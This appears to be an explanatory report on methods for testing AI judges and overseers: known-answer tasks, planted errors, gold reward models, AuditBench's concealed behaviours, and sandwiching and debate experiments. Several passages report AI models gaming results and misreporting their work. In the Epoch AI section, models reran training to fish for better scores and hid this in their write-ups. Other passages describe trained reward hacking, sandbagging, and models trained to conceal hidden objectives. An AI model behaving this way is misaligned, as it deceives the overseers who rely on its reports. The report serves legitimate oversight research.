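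Some large sets of records are too unreliable to use this way. Conference decisions are one example, even though thousands of research papers have a recorded verdict. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A judge that agreed with 95% of one committee's decisions would most likely have seen those decisions before.

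### Answers the model has already seen

Public records end up in training data. A model that has seen a test item and its answer may recall the answer without being able to work it out. This problem is called contamination, and it makes the model's score a poor guide to how well it would judge items that nobody has answered. One defence is to test the model on research published after its training data ended.

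Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. The test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, two AI models that had never seen SDPO, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The known answer was the improvement that SDPO had achieved. Because the researchers compared improvements rather than ideas, the models were free to find a completely different method.

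Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. When the researchers compared results at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models, Fable 5 and Sol, reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing work that their methods drew on.

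Although Epoch AI was testing the models as researchers, not as judges, the result shows why known answers are useful for testing a judge of research. A judge that read only the write-ups could easily have accepted the claimed improvements. Epoch AI could see how small the improvements were because it had the training runs and a human result for comparison.

This kind of test doesn't stay valid for long. Before the researchers had finished writing up their results, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account of the work never named the method, but it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it and gave up. Even the models that knew the answer failed to match the original result, so contamination didn't make the task trivial, but their scores no longer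 measure invention.

Keeping the tasks secret is another defence. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses eight unreleased AI research tasks to measure how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, provide the baseline, and a separate AI agent does all the coding. The best of 20 models, Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

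That result looks very different from Epoch AI's, but the two tests used different models and kinds of task. Sherburn's tasks fix the research problem in advance, while Epoch AI asked for a new method from first idea to working code. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI research ability from two well-protected tests, depending on which kind of task has an answer on record. Keeping tasks secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for wrong answers or ambiguous wording.

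### Unpublished research, graded by its authors

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, using questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage to write a conference paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

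The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The authors criticized the choice of data, unclear writing and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. Agents have beaten human experts at several AI research tasks that a program can score, so these failures are a reason to doubt that success on easily graded tasks carries over to open-ended ones.

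During the experiment, the agents also sent drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper and the conference's review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the authors' own objections. For example, both the reviewer and one of the authors complained that the personality traits in the first paper looked hand-picked.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that this result can't establish the AI reviewer's accuracy, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Two papers also provide almost no evidence about misses, since with n = 2 the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78% on the miss rate. The study could have begun to measure false alarms if the AI reviewer had also graded good papers on the same questions, such as the authors' own.

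The reviewer was more lenient than the authors, mostly returning "weak reject" where they gave firmer rejections. It listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. A rubric that weights every fault equally would have the same problem. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, even recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

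The authors' grades aren't a perfect record either. After months of work on a question, they knew things an ordinary reviewer wouldn't, but they may also have become attached to their own approach, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The papers were bad enough that these biases probably didn't change the verdicts. They would matter more for a borderline paper, where a judge most needs testing.

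### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no specialist knows the right answer, but each can reject some wrong ones. A cardiologist, for example, may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial answers.

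Each question has K options, one of which is correct, and each option has its own specialist. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask that specialist whether the option in their field is correct. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one wrong option. Because the specialist is picked at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

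Let A be the model's accuracy. The model gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − A. There are K − 1 wrong options, so when the model is wrong, the chance that it chose the ruled-out one is 1/(K − 1). The rate r at which the model picks the ruled-out option is therefore:

$$r = \frac{1-A}{K-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = 1 - (K-1)\,r$$

With four options and a rate of 5%, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. This estimate doesn't require knowing the correct answer to any of the questions used.

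The price is precision, because each "no" carries less information than a correct answer. To be as precise as one full answer, the estimate needs this many ruled-out options:

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

At 85% accuracy with four options, each full answer is equivalent to about 3.4 ruled-out options. That number grows quickly with more options and lower accuracy. Yin and colleagues also tested a model on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. It was right only about 22% of the time, so each full answer was equivalent to about 65 ruled-out options.

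The estimate depends heavily on assigning options to specialists evenly at random. Suppose a model is wrong on 15% of questions and always picks the most tempting wrong option when it errs. If specialists choose which options to reject, they may reject only the obviously wrong ones, which the model never picks. The rate r is then zero, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. Random assignment prevents this, provided the specialists answer every question they receive, including the difficult ones.

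Specialists' mistakes also affect the accuracy estimate. If 2% of the options they ruled out are actually correct, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's, an 85% accurate model appears to be about 80% accurate. If specialists reject correct answers only on questions where the model also rejects them, the estimate stays near 85%. Shared mistakes are therefore harder to notice, as they are with ordinary human grades.

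The experiments so far mostly confirm the algebra. On a set of medical exam questions, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 92.67%, against 92.66% when Yin and colleagues used every correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the average was a point too low, but the three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The team generated the ruled-out options from answer keys, so these results don't show how reliably cardiologists or financial analysts can rule out an option.

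The team also used the estimates to improve AI agents automatically. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, which suggests that partial answers are useful for training as well as testing. However, the method needs a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could fit this form, such as by asking each engineering team whether a bug comes from its part of a product, but it is much harder to see what the options would be for a literature review.

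### AI reviewers in a real investigation

In 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving a swarm of AI agents. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had about 1,300 transcripts to read, some of them millions of tokens long, along with 1.2 million pieces of files. METR relied on AI reviewers for much of the analysis and spent roughly $400,000 on them. In its report, as Hall and Thompson quote it, METR calls these reviewers "often-unreliable" and warns that they may have made mistakes it didn't catch.

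Hall and Thompson measured how reliable such reviewers are, using an earlier METR collection of AI agent transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. They tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task.

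How useful those rates are depends on how common misbehaviour is. If 13 of 1,300 transcripts contain sandbagging, a reviewer with these rates would catch about 10 and miss 3. It would also flag about 64 transcripts that contain none, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Catching more of the 13 would mean accepting even more false alarms, which is why Hall and Thompson think such reviewers are unsuitable when it is important to catch nearly every case.

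They are more optimistic about using AI reviewers to estimate how common misbehaviour is overall. If the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates are known, simple algebra can correct for them. In the example, the reviewer flags 5.75% of transcripts, so the estimated share of sandbagging is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%, which is correct. But the estimate is fragile when misbehaviour is rare. If the false-alarm rate on the new transcripts is really 6% and the calculation still assumes 5%, the estimate is about 2.3%, more than double the true share.

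There are good reasons to expect the rates to change. The labelled transcripts came from agents working on benchmark tasks, and researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to do badly. The labels are also human judgments, which may be wrong. In its own investigation, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. This systematic error is likely to do the most harm when an agent's account is convincing but wrong. Hall and Thompson didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol, so their detection rates can't show how much this error mattered.

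## Synthetic ground truth: building the right answer into the task

Known-answer tasks depend on someone having already found the answer, and the recorded answer may be wrong or may be in the judge's training data. Researchers can avoid both problems with synthetic ground truth, which they create by planting an error themselves. If they change one number in a report, they know exactly where that error is, even if no reader would notice it.

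Building the right answer into a task makes very hard tests possible, because nobody has to be able to find the answer. But results on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

### Planted errors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. Paid contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the bugs from being too easy to find. Then they compared several critiques of the code and recorded whether each one had identified the planted bug.

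The written description makes grading much simpler. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The team also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had caught. Its advantage was smaller there, with contractors preferring its critiques 63% of the time.

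The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than those in the other set, and they came in a different mix of types. Because most of the training data contained planted bugs, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them, which a test on planted bugs alone would have hidden.

Neither set included natural bugs that people miss, which matter most when human judgment is unreliable. McAleese and colleagues came closer by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second raters without critiques marked answers rated flawless down that far only 6% of the time. The comparison is uneven because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group. The result is still good evidence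 that training on planted bugs can help a critic find natural errors that a person overlooked, and most of these answers weren't even code. But people had to confirm each error, so the result covers only errors they can recognize once they are pointed out.

In a harder experiment, the team gave contractors pairs of programs for difficult competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the correct program in each pair. Critiques from an early critic model didn't significantly help them.

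More recent studies plant errors in research papers, which are closer to the reports that AI research agents write. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI reviewers found the first batch too easy, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. An AI judge of literature reviews might well overlook a missing study in the same way.

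The best system wrote 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. Nobody checked whether the other comments were correct, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, at three levels of severity, in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They also gave each reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper. A subtle error might be a second decimal place that differs between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one percentages that add up to more than 100. The best systems caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 11.9%.

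For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on the unaltered copies were clearly false. The team's own reviewer, Skepthical, made 106 comments on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three of the 106 were clearly false. Most papers already have real faults, so an unaltered paper can't serve as an example of a sound one, and planting an error establishes only that the paper contains that error.

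### A gold reward model

Planted errors test a judge on fixed outputs. To study what happens when a model trains against a flawed reward, researchers need the true score at every stage, and human grades for that many outputs would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, solved this by declaring one reward model to be the truth:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called it the gold reward model. Whatever score it gave an answer was, by definition, correct.
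2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the better one in each.
3. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. These were the proxies.
4. They optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded both scores as they went.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far optimization had gone, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has moved away from the original model's. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed these curves:

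$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Both curves show the gold score relative to the original model's average. The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who saw only that score would think the model was still improving.

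The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers raises d to 3, and the gold score drops to 0.75 because the extra search finds answers that the proxy overrates.

Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

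Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with equal error on held-out labels hold up about equally well under optimization, regardless of their size. This mildly supports ordinary held-out validation, but only where the labels are always correct, as they were by definition in this study.

A reward signal can depart from the labels, and the labels can depart from what people want. The experiment measures only the first gap, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. The gold model was trained on human comparisons, so it may well overrate persuasive wrong answers. If it does, its score would go up when a model learned to write them, and the experiment would count this as an improvement. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so their mistakes may have been more alike than a proxy's and a person's. If so, the experiment would understate how far proxies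 diverge from people in practice.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, in training methods that don't have a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. The general shape therefore doesn't depend on one gold model. But GPT-4 is also a language model with its own biases, so the result is little evidence of how far labels differ from what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiment as its closest empirical forerunner.

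### A known bias added to a clean reward

An AI judge usually has several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add one themselves. An AI judge first grades an answer against a rubric, which gives the clean reward. A second judge then checks the answer for one chosen feature, such as praise of itself, and adds a bonus if it finds it:

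$$\text{training reward} = \text{clean reward} + 0.5\,b$$

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. An answer worth 0.6 that includes praise for its own thoroughness therefore scores 1.1, more than a perfect answer without such praise. The researchers train the model on the total but record the two parts separately.

They tried four biases (certain words, a fixed format, a blessing or polite tone, and self-praise) on two kinds of task. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance. For each of the six, they marked a reference step for the start of hacking, based on when the bonus became common and the feature became visible in high-scoring answers.

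The team used this setup to test methods of detecting reward hacking. A detector is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the split between clean reward and bonus, and must identify when the hacking started. The team built an AI agent to do this. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the model is exploiting, and then searches for the step where the exploitation began.

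| Task and added bias | Reference step | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 |
| Following instructions, fixed format | 301 | 383 |
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 |
| Health questions, tone | 68 | 75 |
| Health questions, certain words | 91 | 86 |
| Health questions, self-praise | 460 | 454 |

The agent was off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the fixed format, which appeared gradually. Simpler monitors, which checked each sampled step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

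These are good results, but all six runs contained reward hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The two runs where no hacking appeared would have been a natural place to start measuring that. The agent can also date the hacking correctly but misidentify its cause. With a different underlying model, it dated the self-praise on health questions to within one step but attributed it to a format template, so a developer who acted on that diagnosis would have fixed the wrong thing.

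The added biases also leave visible traces, such as a phrase that a program can count. A preference for confident conclusions over correct ones would be much harder to spot. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) similarly found, using synthetic examples of reward hacking in code, that models were significantly worse at detecting hacks that depended on the code's meaning than hacks that showed in its syntax.

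The clean reward may itself be biased, because it is an ordinary AI judge's score. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased only in the sense that it contains no added bonus. To check it, two of them divided up answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps and graded them with the same rubrics the judge used. Their grades differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That is small next to a bonus of 0.5, but an average of absolute differences doesn't show whether the judge's errors are mostly in one direction or grow during training. More importantly, the check relies on human graders, so it covers only what people can grade and would miss any error they share with the judge.

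The detection results are fairly safe from this objection, because the reference steps depend on the bonus and the visible feature, neither of which requires the clean reward to be right. The claim that answers got worse during hacking does depend on the clean reward being right, but a health benchmark offers some outside support. The model scored 36.1 on it after training with the self-praise bias, compared with 47.4 after training without any added bias.

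### Models with a planted flaw

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a whole model, then ask auditors to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. But human auditors are scarce, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

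*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent questions a model, sometimes with extra tools, then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.

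With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which another model writes varied passages of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest type, but no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. Researchers who had built only the easiest type would have been too confident in recommending that tool.

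*How to train your model organism* (2026) points to one reason for such differences. Across models with planted biases, how readily a model described its bias correlated at 0.79 with how often an auditor without access to its internals found it. A high success rate may therefore depend more on how readily the models describe their biases than on the auditor's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind leaves traces inside a model that a flaw with more diffuse origins might not. And because the agent has ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones, its score doesn't show whether it could be trusted to clear a model with no hidden flaw.

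### Do results on planted errors carry over to natural ones?

Suppose a judge is good at finding some kinds of error and bad at others. Its overall score then depends on the mix of errors in the test. The figures below are invented:

| Kind of error | Judge catches | Share of planted errors | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong statistical test | 70% | 40% | 30% |
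| Missing information | 10% | 10% | 60% |

This judge catches 74% of the planted errors but only 36% of the natural ones. If the developer knew what share of natural errors each kind makes up, they could easily correct the score by reweighting. Litvak suggests estimating these shares from what AI reviewers find in real papers. If reviewers catch only a tenth of some kind of error, there are presumably ten times as many as they report. Litvak admits that this fails for any kind of error that no system catches, since there are no reports to scale up, and those are the errors a developer most needs to know about.

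Planted errors can also differ from natural ones of the same kind. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to write contradictions into papers, then asked people to rate 50 of them. The raters found that 34% did not fit with the neighbouring sentences. The study argues that this should make the errors easier to find, so reviewers that still miss them have a real weakness. It also means that a reviewer that catches an error may have noticed the poor fit rather than the contradiction.

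Synthetic errors can look real to experts and still not match the mix of errors people make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of AI-written buggy programs for students' work and rated their errors as more plausible than real ones. But the AI's bugs were mostly tidy mistakes in conditions and boundaries, while real students' mistakes were messier and more varied.

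A close match between planted and natural mistakes may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on reasoning with planted mistakes to teach them to correct their own. On multiplication problems, the planted mistakes covered nearly all of those the model naturally made, but the models still didn't learn to correct themselves. Fixing one's own work is a different skill from judging someone else's, so this result only suggests that judging could have the same problem.

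Apart from CriticGPT, the best evidence that planted errors can reveal natural ones comes from medicine. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based checker then flagged nine of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right to order nothing but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify this, so the grader had missed the same kind of fault in real runs as in the altered records. The study could find only the kinds of natural fault that someone had written a rule for.

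Stronger evidence would come from running the same judges on planted and natural errors in the same material, with experts annotating the natural ones, and comparing the catch rates. If results on planted errors predicted which judge did better on natural errors and where each one failed, developers would have some reason to rely on planted errors where natural ones can't be checked. It would also help to plant errors in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with hidden behaviours, and trust only results that hold for all of them. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the errors, since a model's deliberate mistakes may resemble its accidental ones more than a contractor's do.

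### Ten reports, five planted errors

Suppose a developer wants to test an AI judge of medical research reports. The developer takes ten reports that specialists have checked and plants a statistical error in five of them. For example, one treatment halves a risk, from 2% to 1%, but the altered report says it lowers the risk by 50 percentage points. The judge reads the reports one at a time and rejects all five altered ones.

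Rejecting all five flawed reports means little unless the judge also accepted the other five. A judge that flipped a coin for each report would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries, so a perfect result is unlikely to come from guessing. The developer should then check that the judge identified the planted error in each flawed report.

Even then, the result is weak evidence of a low miss rate. With five flawed reports and no misses, the exact formula from the last section gives an upper limit of 45%. The judge would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row to bring the limit below 5%. The 45% limit also applies to false alarms, assuming the five unaltered reports are sound.

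A better design uses each report twice, once with the error and once without, and has the judge grade the copies separately. If the verdict changes, the planted error is the likely reason, even if the report has other faults that nobody noticed. If most reports in real use are sound, most of the test reports should be too. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* found that models' ability to detect hacks depended strongly on how common hacks were in each batch.

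A poor score would be more informative. If the judge missed two of the five errors, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses at least 8% of errors like these. These are about as simple as statistical errors get, so there would be little point in testing the judge on subtler ones.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the judge notices a missing trial or a citation that doesn't support its claim, because the developer planted neither error. A model trained against this judge would learn to avoid confusing percentages with percentage points, but the test wouldn't show whether it had also learned to leave out the trials that disagree.

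## Sandwiching experiments: holding the experts back until the end

Experts reading ordinary outputs can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. But if they help build a reward signal, its success doesn't show that people without their knowledge could have built one. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts therefore supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the result only after the non-experts have finished.

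Suppose a developer wants to know whether ordinary readers, helped by an AI assistant, can grade research reports on genetics. The readers grade 200 reports without consulting a geneticist, and geneticists then grade the same 200. If the grades match, the readers' method works on reports that geneticists can assess. The match is only indirect evidence that the method will work on reports that nobody can assess, which is where the developer wants to use it.

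### Cotra's proposal

The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's example was GPT-3, which had been trained on a large amount of medical text and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on an internet forum. By default, though, its answers resembled those of a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had.

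Cotra suggested practising on tasks where someone can still check the answer. Experts first train a model on the task, which shows what good performance looks like. Non-experts then try to reach the same standard without input from the experts. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code, and people who speak only English might supervise translation into French with just a dictionary.

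The experiment tests a method of helping the non-experts. Cotra's suggestions included training other models to explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, splitting a problem among many people, and having the model explain its work in simpler terms. The method must not depend on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, because it would then fail in subjects they don't know.

### The inner and outer loops

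Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the three parties more exactly. The experts can judge the model's work and do so in good faith. The model has most of the knowledge the task requires but doesn't reliably use it. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge. A full experiment then goes like this:

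1. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task well, and keep revising their approach until they are convinced that it does.
2. The experts review the model's work and compare it with that of a model trained under their own supervision.
3. The researchers improve the method of supervision, and the non-experts start again.

The first step is the inner loop, and the whole cycle is the outer loop. The outer loop ends when the researchers can say whether any method of this type is good enough and, if none is, how often these methods fail and how much harm the failures would do.

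In real use, nobody could review the work afterwards, so Bowman and colleagues want a method that works the first time, without feedback from the experts in the outer loop. The non-experts have to get good work out of the model and also recognize when they have it. If they stop too early in an experiment, the experts correct them and the researchers learn from the mistake, but in real use the same mistake would go unnoticed.

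Running the outer loop many times also weakens the final result because, as with judges, one of many methods may pass by luck. A better final test would try the chosen method only once, in a subject that wasn't used to develop it.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants could question the model in a chat window but couldn't retrain it or look inside it. The researchers also used published answer keys in place of experts, which limited them to multiple-choice questions.

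The questions came from two benchmarks. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model, a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chat assistant that had the whole story in its input.

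Ten people took part, five for each benchmark. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone. The results exclude one person from each group who did far better alone than the others and also beat the model, because these two weren't non-experts in the sense the design requires.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
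| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone on both benchmarks. They also beat their own unaided scores, by as much as 36 points for the combined vote on QuALITY. With 100 questions, a score near 75% has a margin of error of up to about 8 points, so the lead over the model is rather uncertain. The improvement over unaided scores on QuALITY is much too large to be chance.

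The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. The combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the 22 wrong answers on MMLU had this highest confidence, as did about 11 of the 14 on QuALITY. A developer who kept only the most confident answers would have kept most of the errors.

Part of this overconfidence arises because the researchers combined votes by multiplying the participants' stated probabilities. If four people are each 80% sure of an answer, its combined probability is almost 100%. This method treats the participants' mistakes as independent, although they had all consulted the same model. Individuals were less overconfident. Their average confidence with the model's help was 80% on MMLU and 75% on QuALITY, fairly close to their accuracy.

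With the model's help, the average gap between individuals' confidence and their accuracy shrank from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but grew from 6 to 12 on MMLU. One likely reason is that participants could check the model's claims about a QuALITY story by asking for a quotation and searching for it in the text. They couldn't check MMLU claims about law or chemistry this way. The best they could do was reset the conversation and ask again, for instance by turning each option into a separate true-or-false question.

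The experiment also left out what may be the hardest part of sandwiching, which is deciding without feedback that the method is reliable. Participants saw the correct answer after each question. The feedback probably didn't raise their scores much, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't think their results justify using the method in high-stakes situations.

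### Debates with human judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Each system therefore has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, whereas a chatbot has little incentive to point out its own. Debate also suits sandwiching because one side has to defend a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues point out that this makes even a normally helpful model behave like one that is trying to mislead people.

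Early debate experiments with human judges had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with debates between unreliable experts, and Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues conclude from this literature that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Sandwiching experiments are designed to meet that condition, but many ordinary grading tasks don't meet it.

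*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. The researchers recruited judges who accepted the scientific consensus and judges who were sceptical of it. Each judge assessed a claim before and after either a debate or a consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy in both groups.

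Judges who accepted the consensus switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. In both conditions, about 64% of their initial answers were right, so they abandoned roughly a third of their right answers after consultancy and about an eighth after debate. Because the comparison is with one-sided advice, it is better evidence that debate limits the damage from a misleading adviser than that debate helps people judge better than they would alone.

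Using weaker AI models as the judges in these experiments would be much cheaper than using people, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the two respond differently to debate. A debate method that fails with model judges might therefore still work with people.

### Does assistance make people repeat the model's errors?

A person can score higher with a good AI assistant simply by copying its answers. Copying adds nothing to the assistant's own judgment, and the person stops catching its mistakes. To detect copying, researchers have to look separately at the items the assistant gets right and those it gets wrong.

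Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested human raters and an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini models. The task was to say whether each sentence was accurate, and labels from high-quality human raters served as ground truth. The fact-checker, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary rater. But it had low confidence in its verdicts on 280 sentences, and on those it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. Using the people's verdicts for these 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

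The team then tried nine kinds of assistance on the harder sentences, with a separate group of raters for each. Only one significantly improved average accuracy on the 280. It showed raters the search results and selected quotations from web pages, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict.

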